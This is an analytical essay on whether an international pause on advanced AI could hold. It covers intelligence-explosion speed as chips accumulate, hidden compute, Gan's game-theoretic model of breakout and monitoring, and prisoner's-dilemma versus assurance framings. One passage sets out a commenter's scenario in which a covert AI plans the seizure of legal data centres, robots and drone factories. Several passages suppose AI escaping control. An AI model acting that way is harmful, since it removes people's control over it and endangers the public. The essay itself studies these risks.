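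With Davidson's value of 5 for s, two tenfold increases by 2033 would make the explosion 25 times faster, shortening it to about 15 days. Four tenfold increases by 2040 would make it 625 times faster, shortening it to about 14 hours. Most of the acceleration comes early, because the chip stock grows fastest in the first four years. By the start of 2034, the explosion would already take about four days.

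The 5x figure comes from the AI Futures Project, and Davidson's post gives no derivation for it. It must come from modelling, since nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. It implies that the speed of progress scales with the amount of compute raised to the power of 0.7, so doubling the chips makes progress about 1.6 times faster. It is plausible that progress speeds up less than proportionally, because more compute lets a project run more experiments at once, but some will duplicate others and some will have to wait for earlier results.

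| Speed-up from each 10x in computing power | Length of explosion in 2033 | Length of explosion in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3x | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5x | 15 days | 14 hours |

In 2033, rivals that need two weeks to respond would still have a response window of almost four weeks with a 3x speed-up, but less than a day with a 5x speed-up. In 2040, they would have no window even with a 3x speed-up.

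The formula also assumes that more chips speed up every part of the work. A commenter on Forethought's post objected that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment takes a week, the project must wait a week, however many chips it has. Suppose such waiting takes up 5 per cent of the original year, or about 18 days. With s at 5, the explosion would then last 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040, so all the chips added between those dates would save less than two weeks.

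AI systems might avoid much of the waiting, for example by replacing physical tests with simulations. But to compress a year into a day, they would have to remove nearly all of it immediately, before they could check that their shortcuts worked. The 2040 result therefore deserves much less confidence than the 2033 result.

A larger chip stock could also make possible an intelligence explosion that would not otherwise occur. Forethought notes that even once AI systems could do AI research, a shortage of computing power might prevent them from rapidly improving their successors. In that case, a breakout in 2030 would stall. If Plan A then expanded the chip stock, it would remove the shortage while the permitted systems stayed below the limit.

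### Seizing declared compute

Davidson's calculation applies to a defector that uses declared compute, meaning chips whose location and use are reported and inspected under the agreement. Such a defector gains as the legal stock of chips grows. It doesn't need to hide any chips, but it has to finish, or at least get far enough ahead, before the others stop it. Plan A is meant to prevent this by placing each country's data centres where its rival could destroy them.

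Plan A would also narrow the gap between rivals. In Forethought's figures, the United States has 80 per cent of the world's computing power before the deal and China has 8 per cent, but in 2040 they have 35 and 20 per cent. Suppose that before the deal the United States could have completed an intelligence explosion in one year using only its own chips. By the 5x rule, China, with a tenth as many chips, would have needed five years. In 2040 the United States would need about 25 hours and China about 37, if both had the same methods.

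Before the deal, a Chinese government considering a breakout would have expected the United States to overtake it easily. In 2040, a head start of half a day could be enough to finish first, which gives each government more reason to pre-empt the other. The 25- and 37-hour figures are no more reliable than the 14-hour figure for the whole world, but a ratio of 1.5 to 1 instead of 5 to 1 does not depend on how long the explosion takes.

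### Running a covert project

A covert project starts with far fewer chips, and its stock may not grow at all. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a LessWrong post from the AI Futures Project, quotes the project's estimate that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that both sides acted competently. The median is equivalent to about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them later.

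According to Astral Codex Ten, the project expects inspectors to locate 98.5 per cent of chips. It calculates that a military AI effort using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Under the 5x rule, if the world's whole stock of chips could complete the explosion in a year, 1.5 per cent of it would take about 19 years. This is more a check on the arithmetic than independent evidence, because the rule comes from the same organisation.

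Even a small share of the world's chips can provide a lot of computing power. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 1.5 million H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow, in about half an hour. The chip estimate is for a deal around 2030, and an earlier agreement would leave fewer chips to hide. But a hidden stock that looks negligible beside Plan A's data centres would seriously threaten a pause with a low cap.

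New methods help a covert project more than new legal chips do. One Plan A author told a commenter that "algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". A project with 1.5 per cent of the original stock has a 67-fold disadvantage in compute. If it could obtain methods that tripled efficiency each year, then after about 3.8 years it could train anything that the whole stock could have trained at the start. At half the normal pace of progress, this would take about 7.7 years. Findings by Gundlach and colleagues suggest it would take longer still, because some methods help small clusters less.

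Researchers might also find a far more efficient method. The same commenter assumed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what an H100 can do. If so, an algorithm as efficient as the brain would let the hidden chips run more than a million human-level minds. Nobody has such an algorithm, but a long pause gives researchers time to look for one. Verification could fail well before methods are efficient enough for consumer-grade hardware, the case Bostrom describes. Astral Codex Ten puts the limit at hardware a university might own.

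How much a covert project matters also depends on what everyone else has. As legal computing power grows 100x, a hidden share of 1.5 per cent falls to 0.015 per cent. A hidden system that would have been the best in the world in 2030 may be worse than a system anyone can use openly in 2035. In the discussion of its announcement, the AI Futures Project argued that 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage under Plan A. The same chips might give a strategic advantage if governments had dismantled the chip supply. In that case, by 2040 the covert project could have improved its methods by 10x to 100x and be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else had almost no AI to respond with.

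The commenter who favoured dismantling replied that Plan A might be the more vulnerable of the two. A covert project that built an AI smarter than the legal ones could use it to plan how to seize a few per cent of the legal clusters, and then run it on them. The project could also take over existing robots and drone factories. In a world without them, a defector would have to build them first, and rivals would probably notice. This is a weakness in the claim that covert projects matter less as legal computing power grows, although the hidden AI would first have to surpass legal systems trained with far more chips.

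Forethought leans towards banning new chips and factories at first while allowing slow progress in software. That would leave less hardware for a defector to seize, but better methods would leak to covert projects. Developers could reduce this risk by favouring methods that work only at large scale, or by designing software that runs badly on the chips a covert project is likely to have. Davidson is unsure which course is safer. He argues for starting with software because governments could add chips later, but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres and factories that had become hugely valuable.

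## A model in which the time to respond shrinks

In the working paper *Agreements Have a Clock*, Texas A&M University economist Gan calculates how long two rival countries could both have good reason to keep a pause as they accumulate chips. His main example gives 18.9 months, but he chose the payoffs for illustration, so this is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The derivation is more useful because it shows which quantities would have to change for a pause to last longer. Gan, the sole author, used Anthropic's AI system Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and checked the output himself.

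### How a trailing country catches up

Gan takes his account of AI progress from a companion paper on domestic safety rules, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The leading country has just built AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, and a follower is six months behind. The stock of chips doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a year's growth quadruples the number of chips but only doubles the speed of research.

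The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods and know-how from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If a is the monthly progress from the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes, the follower moves at a speed of

a + δG.

If the leader stops, the gap narrows and diffusion slows down with it. With a held constant, the follower draws level after

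T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

Suppose the gap is 30 points, the follower's own research adds 1 point a month, and diffusion closes 13 per cent of the remaining gap each month. The follower gains 4.9 points a month at first, and at that speed it would catch up in about 6 months. It actually takes about 12, because diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks.

Those are roughly the proportions in Gan's main example. He took them from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post that put the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months and estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The project's staff wrote the post after most of a week of brainstorming, and they present the figures as judgements. A 6-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress.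 With a 4-month lead the share would be 94 per cent, and with an 8-month lead 58 per cent. In Gan's full model, where research accelerates as AI improves, the share is 81 per cent.

### A fixed gap and a shorter catch-up time

Suppose both countries pause. Each stops its research on more capable AI, and the follower stops adopting the leader's methods, so the gap between them stays at six months. Both keep adding chips, and after 24 months each has 16 times as many as at the start. A secret project that starts then can do its own research four times as fast as one that started on the first day of the pause. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two years.

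Catch-up time only halves while research speed quadruples, because most of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion, which extra chips don't speed up. Similarly, in the simple example, if the follower's own research adds 4 points a month instead of 1, it closes the 30-point gap in about 5 months instead of 12.

In the main example, Gan assumes that the leader can restart its own programme immediately, so the response window equals the catch-up time. A detection standard that works at the start of the pause can therefore fail later. For example, a treaty might require inspectors to find any violation within a year. If a violation begins in month 12 and they find it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found it.

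### How much monitoring deters, and how much is affordable

Each country chooses whether to pause or advance. Gan assigns these payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Symbol | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | T | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | C | 2.5 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | S | 0.6 |

These numbers assume that surviving is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out and the other does not respond. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Keeping the pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Real governments may not rank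 the outcomes this way. If they do, each country is better off advancing whatever the other does, unless monitoring changes the calculation.

Monitoring deters a breakout by making it risky. If inspectors discover the breakout within the response window, the other country restarts and the defector gets only the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the other country gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. A breakout is no longer attractive once the chance of discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32 per cent.

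If discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of m a month, the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this equal to 32 per cent gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln((T − R) / (C − R)) = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383.

Monitoring also costs money. Gan sets the cost to each country at η = 27 for each unit of m. A country joins the agreement only if pausing is still better than racing after it has paid, so C − ηm must be at least R. That gives the most monitoring either country will accept:

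m ≤ (C − R) / η = 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 discoveries a month.

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries a month) | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
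| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 24 inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the burden of inspections would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing, so both would refuse the inspections.

Even before month 18.9, deterrence does not make the agreement fully secure. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that tries a breakout anyway still has a 68 per cent chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent on the first day would take a rate of 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Deterrence in the model works on governments that weigh expected values correctly, but it is much less effective against one that misjudges the odds or likes to gamble. Meeting the two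 conditions also does not guarantee cooperation. Even with enough monitoring, a country that expects its rival to race will race too, so the pause is only one of two stable outcomes.

### The prize stays the same

In this model, a successful breakout is worth 3.2 both on the first day of the pause and two years later. The incentive to break out grows only because a breakout becomes less likely to be discovered in time for a response. If the countries kept monitoring at its initial minimum of 0.0319, the chance of timely discovery would fall from 32 per cent at the start to 24 per cent after one year and 17 per cent after two. The expected value of a breakout would rise from 2.5 to 2.67 and then 2.83, while the value of keeping the pause would stay at 2.5 (before the cost of monitoring, which a country incurs either way).

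This makes the model a conservative version of the argument from overhang in one respect. Forethought and others expect extra chips to increase the prize as well, and the model is very sensitive to this. Raising the breakout payoff from 3.2 to 4, with everything else unchanged, would lengthen the critical window to 12.5 months, which is longer than the follower's 12-month window on the first day, so no agreement could begin.

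The model also leaves out algorithmic overhang, since only chips improve during the pause. Gan assumes chips grow 4x a year. If training methods also improved 3x a year, and sped up a breakout as much as extra chips do, the combined growth would be 12x a year, or a doubling about every 3.3 months. In Gan's results, the last date is month 18.9 when the doubling time is 6 months and month 10.9 when it is 3 months, so a doubling time of 3.3 months would bring it forward to about month 12.

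### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both conditions hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs 1 month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs 2 months to restart | 10.9 |
| Chips double every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
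| In a race, the leader would win 55 per cent of control instead of 50 | 10.8 |
| Unrestrained development would take 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

The cost of monitoring matters so much because it directly sets the critical window. At half the cost, a window of 3.45 months is enough. The agreement then lasts until month 31.8 of a planned 36. After that, the follower could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart, so a known end date protects the last few months of a pause from this kind of breakout.

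Each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. Catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month for each month of the pause, so if the leader needs one more month of warning, the agreement must end roughly four months earlier. Preparing to restart quickly may therefore be more useful than it appears.

Matched safety research is a treaty term requiring the follower to do as much AI safety work as the leader. Gan assumes that the follower learns half as fast without it. In his simulation, matching cuts the chance of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. He applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in the payoffs, which raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes a breakout slightly less attractive, and both countries will pay slightly more for monitoring. Together these effects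 shorten the critical window from 6.89 to 5.44 months. The extra time disappears if verifying the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

That condition may be hard to meet. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators will struggle to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, because most projects will probably involve both. Its proposal is to require companies to publish their safety work, so that any company that improved capabilities under the guise of safety would share the gains with competitors. But in a pause between two countries, any covert project would also get the published gains. In Gan's model, safety research has no effect on capability, so the model does not include this problem.

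Slower growth in chips delays the date, and a complete freeze would stop progress towards it. By month 18.9 in the main example, the follower's own research could run about three times as fast as at the start. Forethought's figures for Plan A have the world's computing power growing by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year in the late 2030s, when Plan A's pause would take place and is supposed to last five years. At those growth rates, a threefold increase in research speed would take about three to eight years instead of 19 months.

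### Rivals that are closer together

Plan A would also make the two countries more alike, which has the opposite effect. Gan keeps the follower six months behind but has it rely less on diffusion and more on its own research. When the diffusion share is 61 per cent instead of 81, catch-up time starts at 9.1 months and the last date for cooperation is month 8.0. At 41 per cent, these figures fall to 7.6 months and month 2.5. A follower with half the leader's chips that keeps pace without diffusion catches up in 6 months, which is shorter than the critical window from the outset. In Forethought's figures, China would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States in 2040. Gan gives no date for Plan A, and it isn't obvious whether the slower growth in chips or the greater similarity between the rivals would matter more.

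Two countries with equal capability need a different measure, because a secret advance puts the defector ahead immediately. Gan supposes instead that a breakout becomes decisive once it has covered as much ground as unrestrained development would cover in its first Δ months. With research speed doubling every year, the response window d months into the pause is

12 × log₂(1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)) months.

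If Δ is 12, the window is 12 months at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two years, and cooperation can last until month 12.4. If a lead of 6 months is enough to be decisive, cooperation can't start at the baseline cost of monitoring. Cheaper monitoring thus extends an agreement between unequal rivals and may make one possible between near equals.

### What counts as a decisive breakout

In the main example, Gan treats the leader as having lost its strategic position once the follower passes the capability at which the leader paused. This is perhaps the weakest step in the argument. He ran the case in which the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months. The follower overtakes after a year, but the leader restarts on schedule with 64 times its original chips, and in month 39.6 it is still the first to build AI that surpasses the best human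 scientists in every field. The follower loses its lead because, once ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed when both have the same AI.

The breakout would benefit the follower only if it gained something lasting from its temporary lead, for example by using its AI to disable the leader's data centres. That would meet Schelling's test for a decisive head start. If the prize goes to whoever reaches the most advanced AI first, a breakout by this follower is never decisive, and the shrinking time to respond doesn't matter.

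A breakout by the leader is a more plausible threat, since the leader does not depend on anyone else's progress. Gan's main example is not very informative about this threat because it fixes the follower's time to respond at 12 months. When Gan lets that time shrink as chips accumulate, and counts 12 months of unrestrained progress as decisive, it becomes the tighter constraint and the last date for cooperation moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4. If the leader has to finish the whole 18-month development path to win, the date stays at month 18.9.

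### An agreement that can only start late

The 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race is one of the chosen payoffs, but the simulated development path that produces the catch-up times is far more dangerous. On that path, a race from the first day ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, and a 36-month pause reduces that to 2.3 per cent. One might expect such a large benefit to make cooperation easy.

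A high enough chance of catastrophe removes the deterrent. If the chance is 80 per cent, racing is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. Waiting while the other side advances is worth at least 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 = 0, since one country advancing alone is no more dangerous than two. A leader that discovers a breakout would therefore rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower knows this, so it loses nothing by being discovered, and no amount of monitoring can deter it.

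The threat becomes believable only after safety research has made a race survivable enough, which takes 6.1 months. Until then, the two countries would have to keep the pause for some reason outside the model, such as trust or fear of the technology. By month 10.4, at the baseline cost of monitoring, cooperation is no longer worthwhile, partly because the time to respond has shrunk and presumably also because the same safety research makes a breakout less dangerous for the country that attempts it.

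Gan also tries a less dangerous path, in which unrestrained development by one country has a 25 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A race carries a 28 per cent risk, and the threat to restart is credible from the first day. But each country will pay less for monitoring because there is less danger to avoid, and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 5.3. For an agreement to last, a race must be bad enough that both countries will pay for monitoring to avoid it, but not so bad that neither would start one in response to cheating. The payoffs in the main example are well within this range, which helps explain why it yields a longer agreement than either version of the simulated risks.

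The 2.3 per cent figure depends on the strong assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. Under that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the follower instead continues until it has also built the most advanced AI, the chance is 79 per cent.

### One decision, perfect evidence and automatic growth

The game covers a single round of decisions at one review date. Real governments would renew or renegotiate a pause many times, and the prospect of future cooperation might persuade them to keep it longer than the model suggests. On the other hand, Gan's inspectors never raise a false alarm, and their findings are public and beyond dispute. The model also assumes that a timely discovery restores the full value of an even race, including when the defector was a week away from overtaking. In practice, a country that learned of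 a breakout so late would start the race in a worse position, so the useful part of the window would be shorter than the catch-up time.

Monitoring has another drawback that Gan does not include in his model. He cites research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country's weaknesses. A government worried about this might refuse inspections even if it could easily afford them.

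In the model, chips accumulate at the same rate whatever the countries do. A ban on large training runs could slow accumulation by discouraging investors from paying for more chips, and a government that feared the end of the pause might speed it up by buying extra chips as insurance. Gan acknowledges that he models neither response.

### How much China depends on American progress

The time to respond depends heavily on how the follower makes its progress. A ChinaTalk estimate from December 2026 gives some idea of whether Gan's 81 per cent diffusion share fits the actual rivalry. It puts Chinese AI about 6 to 7 months behind American AI, and says the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not fast-follow. Fast-following includes distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), buying training data cheaply once it is a few months old, reading about promising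 techniques and stealing secrets.

The estimate relies on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. That advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, which distillation shortens by about 6.5 months. The evidence on distillation is thin, and much of it comes from experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model.

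ChinaTalk thus estimates that fast-following halves China's lag. This doesn't mean that fast-following supplies half of China's monthly progress, so the estimate can't be compared directly with Gan's 81 per cent. The lag can instead be put into his equations. A follower that stays 13.5 months behind with no help from the leader must be able to do research as fast as the leader could 13.5 months earlier. In Gan's model that is about 46 per cent of the leader's current speed, whereas he gives his follower 13 per cent. A follower at 46 per cent that started 6.5 months behind would catch a paused leader in about 8 months, or 9 if it learned nothing more from the leader. With the payoffs in the main example, cooperation would then fail within the first six months of the pause.

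Comparing chips gives a milder result. Under Gan's square-root rule, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power can do research a quarter as fast. That is close to his case with a 61 per cent diffusion share, in which cooperation lasts until month 8.0.

Both calculations are rough. ChinaTalk describes the industry in 2026, before AI does most of the engineering, and a China cut off from American models might keep falling behind instead of settling at a lag of 13 or 14 months. ChinaTalk also suspects that the true American lead is about two months longer than public releases show, because American companies hold back their best models, and that would give more time to respond. Still, both calculations suggest that the follower in Gan's model depends too much on the leader, and that his main example overstates how long a pause between the United States and China could last.

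Gan's assumption that diffusion narrows the gap between companies without reversing it has better support than the rate Gan assumes. Epoch AI argues that copying a leading company's innovations or training on its models mainly helps a company catch up, and that only faster innovation of its own gives it a chance of overtaking. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to agree. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, and a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep narrowing the gap. Gan also assumes that diffusion closes a constant share of the gap each month, which nobody has shown.

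Estimates of the current lag mostly agree with ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives three to six months, and cites an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft that the gap could almost double without distillation.

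American companies are now trying to prevent distillation, and the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that China's lag could grow to about nine months as a result. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion to the follower, with nothing else about it changed, lengthens its catch-up time at the start of a pause from 12 to 14.9 months. The restrictions would add less time if they led Chinese companies to do more research of their own, because that research would keep getting faster as the companies acquired more chips.

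## Whether a state would gain by breaking a pause, and when

Gan assumes that a successful breakout is worth more to a state than keeping the pause. If it is worth less, a shrinking response window does little harm, because neither state wants to break out. Which is worth more depends largely on how likely a breakout is to cause a catastrophe that also harms the state that broke the pause, and on what each state expects the other to do.

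### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. In an assurance game, each side prefers to comply as long as the other does, and cheats only if it fears the other will. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt their partner.

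A change in one number can turn one game into the other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated route to that technology. The country that arrives first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for the added danger. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. Accelerating against a careful rival pays when

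(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, the left-hand side is 2. A country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| Outcome for a country | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates and the rival is careful | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It is careful and the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

With a cost of 1, the country should accelerate whatever its rival does. With a cost of 3, it should be careful if its rival is careful and accelerate if its rival does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) say they think the race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect the race for it to raise the risks of great-power war and loss of control.

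*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post, uses a simpler model in which the value of nobody building superintelligence is zero. If winning has value W and a catastrophe does harm D, a state gains by breaking out against a compliant rival only while the chance of catastrophe is below W / (W + D). For a government that thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. The harm from losing the race doesn't appear in the formula because a state isn't losing while its rival complies. That harm matters once the state doubts its rival's compliance, because it determines how much the state risks by continuing to comply.

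### The claim that pausing is never rational

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* bases its conclusion on minimax regret. The regret of a choice is the difference between what a state got and what it could have got by choosing differently, and the rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. The rule doesn't require probabilities, which, according to the post, nobody can reliably estimate in this case.

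Suppose the status quo is worth 0, winning is worth 5, living under a victorious rival is worth −5, and punishment for a failed breakout is worth −2. If a state pauses and its rival wins, it gets −5 when it could have had 5, a regret of 10. Breaking out and being punished gives it −2 instead of 0, a regret of 2. Under a rule of minimizing the largest possible regret, the state should therefore break out.

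If we add a catastrophe worth −20 to both states, and assume the AI would escape control whoever built it, the largest regret from breaking out is 20 and the rule recommends pausing. The rule recommends breaking out again if a state thinks its own AI might be safe when its rival's would not be, because pausing could then carry a regret of 25. Each state may well believe this. But the recommendation depends so heavily on which outcomes are included that it is weak grounds for calling a pause impossible. It also doesn't show that pausing is a dominated strategy, meaning that breaking out is at least as good in every case and better in some.

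*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* accepts, in its author's reply to a commenter, that the prize becomes a gamble if AI may escape control. The remaining worry is that the states most likely to defect are the most reckless. That is plausible, since a government that underestimates the danger will find breaking the pause more attractive than its rivals do. A pause might therefore fail because of one unusually optimistic government, even if most governments have good reason to keep it.

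### The selfish moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven that summarizes their argument, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon mainly harms the enemy, and the danger to its owner comes from retaliation. An AI that escapes control endangers its developer directly, so even a completely selfish government has a reason not to build it.

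In the model of Roussel and colleagues, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Let H be the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely. Let v be the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and r the rival's chance of winning if both states choose the same policy. Finally, σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state keeps a pause that its rival is keeping if

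H ≥ (v / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × r − 1.

A similar formula gives the harm at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. Setting v to 1 and σ to 0.1 gives these thresholds.

| State | Harm at which it keeps a mutual pause | Harm at which it pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning | any | 1.4 |
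| Follower with a 12 per cent chance of winning | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If two equal rivals both put the harm below 1.6, each would break a pause, so they are in a race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, in which each would pause only if it expected the other to. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. If the rivals are unequal, a harm between 1.4 and 3.6 leads to what Roussel and colleagues call subversion. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, and the follower races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake.

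When rivals are unequal, the follower is therefore the state most likely to break a pause, but it becomes easier to satisfy as the gap closes. Plan A would bring American and Chinese computing power closer together, which could weaken the follower's motive to break out but also make a breakout harder for the leader to counter.

A pause in this model amounts to slow, safe development, since one of the two states still ends up with superintelligence. The states also choose only once, so no overhang can accumulate. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a version with many rounds, it would be rational for a state to pause until it had more to gain from pre-empting its rival than from further safety work.

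They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing opinion polls, expert statements and the safety institutes that several countries set up from 2023. This shows growing concern, but not that any government would give up a decisive advantage because of it. The essay from KU Leuven concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks. A reader replied that China is mostly interested in spreading cheap models through its industry, and that the race to superintelligence is largely an American idea. If so, China would have less to gain from a breakout than these models assume.

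### When the danger alone would keep a state in the pause

Gan treats the choice as a prisoner's dilemma and does not calculate when it would stop being one, but the threshold can be worked out from his payoffs. Breaking the pause while the rival complies is worth 5(1 − p) − 0.8, where p is the chance of catastrophe, 5 is the value of surviving with full control and 0.8 is the cost of development. Keeping the pause is worth 2.5 before the cost of monitoring. The two are equal when p is 34 per cent. A state that thinks catastrophe is more likely than that prefers to comply even without monitoring, as long as it expects its rival to comply too.

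A state's confidence in its rival can be calculated the same way. The figures below use Gan's payoffs, except that a race is assumed, for simplicity, to be no more dangerous than a breakout by one state.

| Chance of catastrophe | Value of an unanswered breakout | Value of a race | Value of waiting while the rival advances | Minimum chance of rival's compliance for a state to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
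| 20% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | none is high enough |
| 35% | 2.45 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 93% |
| 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% |

Just above the crossover, a state complies only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. Inspections still help there, mainly by reassuring each state that the other is complying. At 70 per cent and above, a state has no reason to race even if its rival does.

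The crossover depends on Gan's assumptions. He gives each state half of the control over the future if the pause holds. A state that expected only a fifth would prefer to keep the pause only if it put the danger above 56 per cent. Gan also gives a catastrophe a value of zero. If a government values it at −10, because it cares about its citizens' deaths as well as its lost opportunities, the crossover falls to 18 per cent.

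Published estimates of the danger fall on both sides of these figures. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 per cent or more. Roussel and colleagues use 15 per cent, while the scenario that Gan adapts from the AI Futures Project has a 75 per cent risk from full-speed development. Two governments could therefore read the same research and disagree about which game they are playing.

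Government leaders also have their own interests. A commenter on the August post pointed out that superintelligence built soon might let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Such a leader might accept a risk that would not be worth taking for the country.

### How overhang changes the danger

A faster breakout is harder to respond to, but it may also be more dangerous to the state attempting it, because a project that has to finish in weeks has less time to test each system before building the next.

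Gan's payoffs give an idea of how much extra danger would cancel the effect of the shorter window. With monitoring held at its initial minimum, the chance of timely discovery falls from 32 to 17 per cent over two years as the window shortens. If a breakout's risk of catastrophe stays at 20 per cent, breaking out becomes more attractive than complying. If the risk rises to 28 per cent over those two years, breaking out is no more attractive than it was at the start. At 34 per cent, it would be no better than complying even if inspectors had no chance of discovering it.

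Speed may not raise the risk. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful system in use, which accumulates with time, from the danger of training a stronger system, which accumulates with each step in capability. A fast breakout shortens exposure to the first danger, but the state takes each step knowing less about safety than it would in a slow breakout.

Safety research done during a pause also reduces the danger, which could weaken the pause if it depends on fear. In Gan's scenario, a year of research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later stage of development by almost two thirds. If a breakout would have a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe when the pause begins, both states prefer to comply. At that rate of research, the chance falls to the crossover of 34 per cent in about six months, or a year for a follower that learns half as fast, and the assurance game becomes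 a prisoner's dilemma.

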